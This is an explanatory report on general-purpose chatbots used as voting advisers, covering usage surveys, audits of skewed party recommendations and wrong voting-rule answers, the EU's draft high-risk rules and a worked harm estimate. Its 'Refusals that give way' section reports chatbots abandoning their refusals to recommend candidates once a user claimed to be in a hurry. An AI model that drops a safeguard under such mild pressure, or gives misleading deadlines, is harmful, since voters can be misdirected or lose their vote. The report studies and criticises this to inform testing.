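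Lies about how to vote need a separate estimate. The experiments measured opinions of candidates and policies, so they can't show what happens when a phone call in a cloned voice gives people the wrong election date. Such a call doesn't need a long conversation or a change in anyone's convictions to work. If it reached 100,000 supporters of one candidate and kept 0.5% of them at home, 500 people would lose their vote, and a correction the next morning would come too late.

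## General-purpose chatbots used as voting advisers

Voters can bring AI into an election without any campaign's involvement by asking the assistant they already use whom to vote for. One evening in September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He asked for a list of the races, described his political beliefs and compared the Senate candidates on issues such as immigration. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose".

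Johnson also uses ChatGPT to plan meals. Nobody sold it to him as a voting adviser, so using it as one is off-label, though he had no bad intentions. In one conversation, he used it both to list the races and to recommend candidates, and these uses carry different risks. He could check the list on an official page, though a wrong deadline or polling place can keep someone from voting. There is no official answer to which candidate suits him, so he would probably never discover that a recommendation was poor.

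### How many voters ask

Surveys seldom separate the two uses. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, researchers asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask an AI chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% said they were likely to, 13% said they might and 77% said it was unlikely. The share who said they were likely to was 17.2% among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% among those aged 55 and over.

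Fewer than 10% probably meant to ask for a recommendation, because someone who only wanted a party's housing policy explained could also have truthfully answered "likely". AlgoSoc suspects that people underreport this use of chatbots, which would push the figure back up. Its extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens is too high in any case, because that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

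American figures are even less direct. A Pew Research Center survey cited by NPR found that about half of adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them, but that information could be about anything. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week. If each question came from a different person, that would be roughly one American adult in 400. The estimate comes from an AI-marketing platform, and a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned it, so both stand to gain if campaigns worry about chatbots.

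Anthropic has published the only figure that isolates voting advice. In a sample from late September 2026, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. The share of people who asked is higher. If the average user had 20 conversations that week and nobody asked twice, one user in 500 asked. The sample also came more than five weeks before election day, and many people use voting aids only in the last few days. Asking for a recommendation still looks much rarer than looking up facts.

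### Which parties the chatbots recommend

Shortly before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots' voting recommendations against StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting advice applications (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and the authority gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports a total of 1,500 profiles, which doesn't match 200 for each of 15 parties, and adds that the chatbots had to pick the three best matches.

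The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

The 56% figure should be compared with how often a good adviser would have put the two parties first. That would be about 13% of cases if the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, or just over a third if they had mirrored the electorate, based on the polls cited in torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. The chatbots favoured the two parties on either assumption. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. This result doesn't depend on either assumption.

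Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a model places the voter on one side of politics and then picks a party there that seems a safe choice. Danish results fit this explanation less well. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put Venstre first, although it is a well-known party and one of the country's oldest. The team gave the models no background information, so a chatbot that searches the web might do better.

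Local elections seem to be even harder for chatbots. The Dutch authority repeated its test with five chatbots before the 2026 municipal elections, and fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble, a company blog. Such parties often win a significant share of the local vote.

All these tests used invented voters who stated a full set of views. A real voter may mention two issues and a dislike of one party leader, and may ignore the answer. The tests therefore measure the quality of the advice, but nobody has yet measured how many people follow it.

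### How often the chatbots get voting rules wrong

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) has been testing chatbots' answers to real voters' questions, with research by the consultancy Dewey Square Group. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

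Error rates varied widely around the average for the seven chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

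Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, a connection meant for software, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is sound in principle because voters use the whole system, not just the model. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar, but the comparison was internal and outsiders cannot verify it.

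Other audits found very different rates of faulty answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that 29% of answers to generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November, a day late. According to CyberScoop, States United's *AI and Elections* found that factual error rates fell to zero in 2026, from 6.9% in 2025 for Google's AI answers and 8.2% for ChatGPT. In a study described in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI gave failing grades to 90% of election answers.

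| Audit | What the testers asked | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG | Real voters' logistics questions, seven chatbots | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD | Generic English prompts, six models, ten states | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| States United, 2026 round | Voter questions, two systems, three states | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI | Election questions within a wider news test, four chatbots | Fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

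These rates are not a sound basis for ranking chatbots or years, because they depend on which questions each test includes. Suppose a chatbot gives the right election date 99% of the time and the right identity rules for students 70% of the time. Its error rate would be 1% on a test that covers only dates and 30% on a test that covers only student identity rules.

The measured failure rate depends as much on the definition of failure as on the questions. ISD's 29% falls to 12% if only outdated and inaccurate answers count, which is close to IFPG's 13.9%. But ISD treated all of that 12% as potentially misleading, while IFPG put fewer than half of its faulty answers in that category. Even an error rate of zero can make a system look better than it is. During the States United study, Google replaced many written summaries with lists of links, which contain few claims that could be wrong. The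 two systems also directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

Comparisons within one audit are safer, since every chatbot faced the same questions. For a particular country, an assessor still needs a local test.

### Refusals that give way

NPR also ran its own test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates. It asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about New York races while posing as three voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. All five chatbots declined at first, but they dropped most of their refusals when the supposed voter mentioned being in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had produced a list of candidates for both the liberal and the conservative, but none did so for the independent.

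OpenAI said the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions for such requests. OpenAI's point is fair about frequency, because 15 combinations can't show how often real voters receive such lists. But it is a weak defence of the safeguard, because being in a hurry the night before an election is ordinary behaviour rather than an attack. A provider that tests only the first reply will overestimate how well its refusal works.

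### The EU's draft position

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards from the election entry in point 8(b). Its two examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts, such as how to register, how the institutions work and where to find the parties' official websites.

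A chatbot with neither safeguard is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's general principles, it seems to be high-risk, because a foreseeable high-risk use counts as intended unless the provider consistently excludes it. After the Dutch audit, no large provider can easily argue that voting advice is unforeseeable. But point 8(b) also requires intention, and a provider could say that it never intended to influence votes and only failed to stop people asking for advice. EPD leans towards treating such a chatbot as high-risk, but finds the rule hard to spot in the drafting and wants the Commission to state which safeguards suffice.

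The draft also sets no standard for refusals, so it is unclear whether a refusal is "sufficient" if the chatbot answers on the third prompt. Johnson's conversation raises another difficulty, because a chatbot that compares candidates by the user's own criteria does nearly everything that a high-risk voting advice application does, but doesn't name the candidate who fits best.

The answer matters because nobody else would have the duties, since the voter is a private person and has none under the Act. The position is clearer for a dedicated site. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, someone built the voting aid keus.nl on Claude. Its maker took it offline after reports that it was full of errors. A site designed to recommend parties is a voting advice application, so it would be high-risk under the draft, and its builder would be the provider.

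There is little enforcement for now because the high-risk duties have not begun. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026), written answers to the Dutch parliament, the interior minister said that no Dutch authority had the power to act against AI voting aids for being unreliable or opaque. The minister was relying on talks with providers and warnings to voters. Brazil already has stricter rules, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes recommendations by four chatbots there as violations of electoral law.

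### Refusal or help

The Dutch authority wants providers to prevent the use of chatbots for voting advice. Van der Burgt compares it with requests for help in making improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline. The comparison is strained because every voter is supposed to choose a party. The better argument for refusal is that voters can't see why a chatbot chose a party, whereas StemWijzer and Kieskompas publish how they work.

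A chatbot that refuses also withholds help that voting advice applications don't give, such as explaining unfamiliar terms. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand ten of the 38 questions in Germany's Wahl-O-Mat may answer those at random. More than a quarter of the result is then noise. In Zhu's study, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy the chatbot and to feel better informed, although feeling informed is weaker evidence than a test of knowledge. Zhu still opposes asking a chatbot which party is best, and would prefer that voters ask it about the parties.

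Some developers have built chatbots specifically for voters. Wahl.Chat, launched before Germany's 2025 election, draws on party manifestos, attributes each position to the party and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't address a question. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide rated it as unbiased and reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot that can argue against the user's position on a ballot measure or ask what would change it. Its developers are still studying whether this helps voters. Results from these purpose-built tools don't show that a general-purpose assistant would do as well.

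How much a refusal harms a voter depends on what other help is available. A Dutch voter whom ChatGPT refuses to advise can easily use StemWijzer instead. A race for a state assembly seat may have no such tool and hardly any news coverage. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for such races for this reason, but a model probably also has the least information about them. A voter interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found using a chatbot easier than the research he used to do, but wasn't sure that everything it told him was correct.

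### Assessing the use

Suppose the provider of a general assistant assesses this use before a national election with 10 million voters and 15 parties.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Domain | Elections |
| Purpose | Deciding which party to vote for |
| Capability | Compares a voter's stated views with what the model has learned or found about the parties |
| AI user | A voter, in private |
| AI subject | The same voter, though a skewed result also affects the parties and everyone they govern |
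| Legal class in the EU | Outside the high-risk class if the assistant reliably declines or gives only neutral facts; otherwise unclear |
| Who checks the output | Usually nobody |

The provider can use the Dutch audit to estimate the harm. If the two favoured parties should have come first in 13% of cases and came first in 56%, at least 43% of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose 3% of 10 million voters ask a chatbot which party to vote for, and 5% of those who get a wrong answer follow it. Then 10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.43 × 0.05 = 6,450 people vote for a party that doesn't suit them best. In a proportional parliament of 150 seats, one seat takes about 67,000 votes, so this is roughly a tenth of a seat.

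The share of voters who ask a chatbot for advice and the share of misadvised voters who follow it are both guesses. The 5% used for the second is in line with the experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate, but people who ask for advice may be more willing to take it. If 1% to 10% of voters ask and 1% to 20% of the misadvised follow the advice, the result ranges from 430 votes to 86,000, the latter being enough for more than one seat. The errors also favour the same parties each time, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

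Factual questions need a separate entry in the risk assessment. If 5% of 10 million voters ask a chatbot how to cast a ballot, 5.9% of those who ask get a misleading answer, and one in fifty of those misled loses their vote because of it, 590 votes are lost. Refusing all election questions would prevent those losses, but it would also turn away the 470,500 people who would not have been misled.

The provider should therefore have the assistant decline to recommend a party or candidate, however often the user asks, and link to an established voting advice application where one exists. The assistant should still answer questions about the parties, attributing each position to a manifesto or an official site and saying so when it finds neither. Every answer about deadlines, identity documents or polling places should link to the election authority's page.

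The refusal is of little use unless the assistant maintains it throughout a conversation. If the assistant gives in half the time, about 3,200 of the 6,450 misdirected votes would remain. Before release, the provider should test the refusal with impatient follow-ups and with voters from every party, and count how many factual questions the assistant wrongly refuses. The provider should repeat the tests before each election, because parties and deadlines change, and after any update to the model or its instructions.
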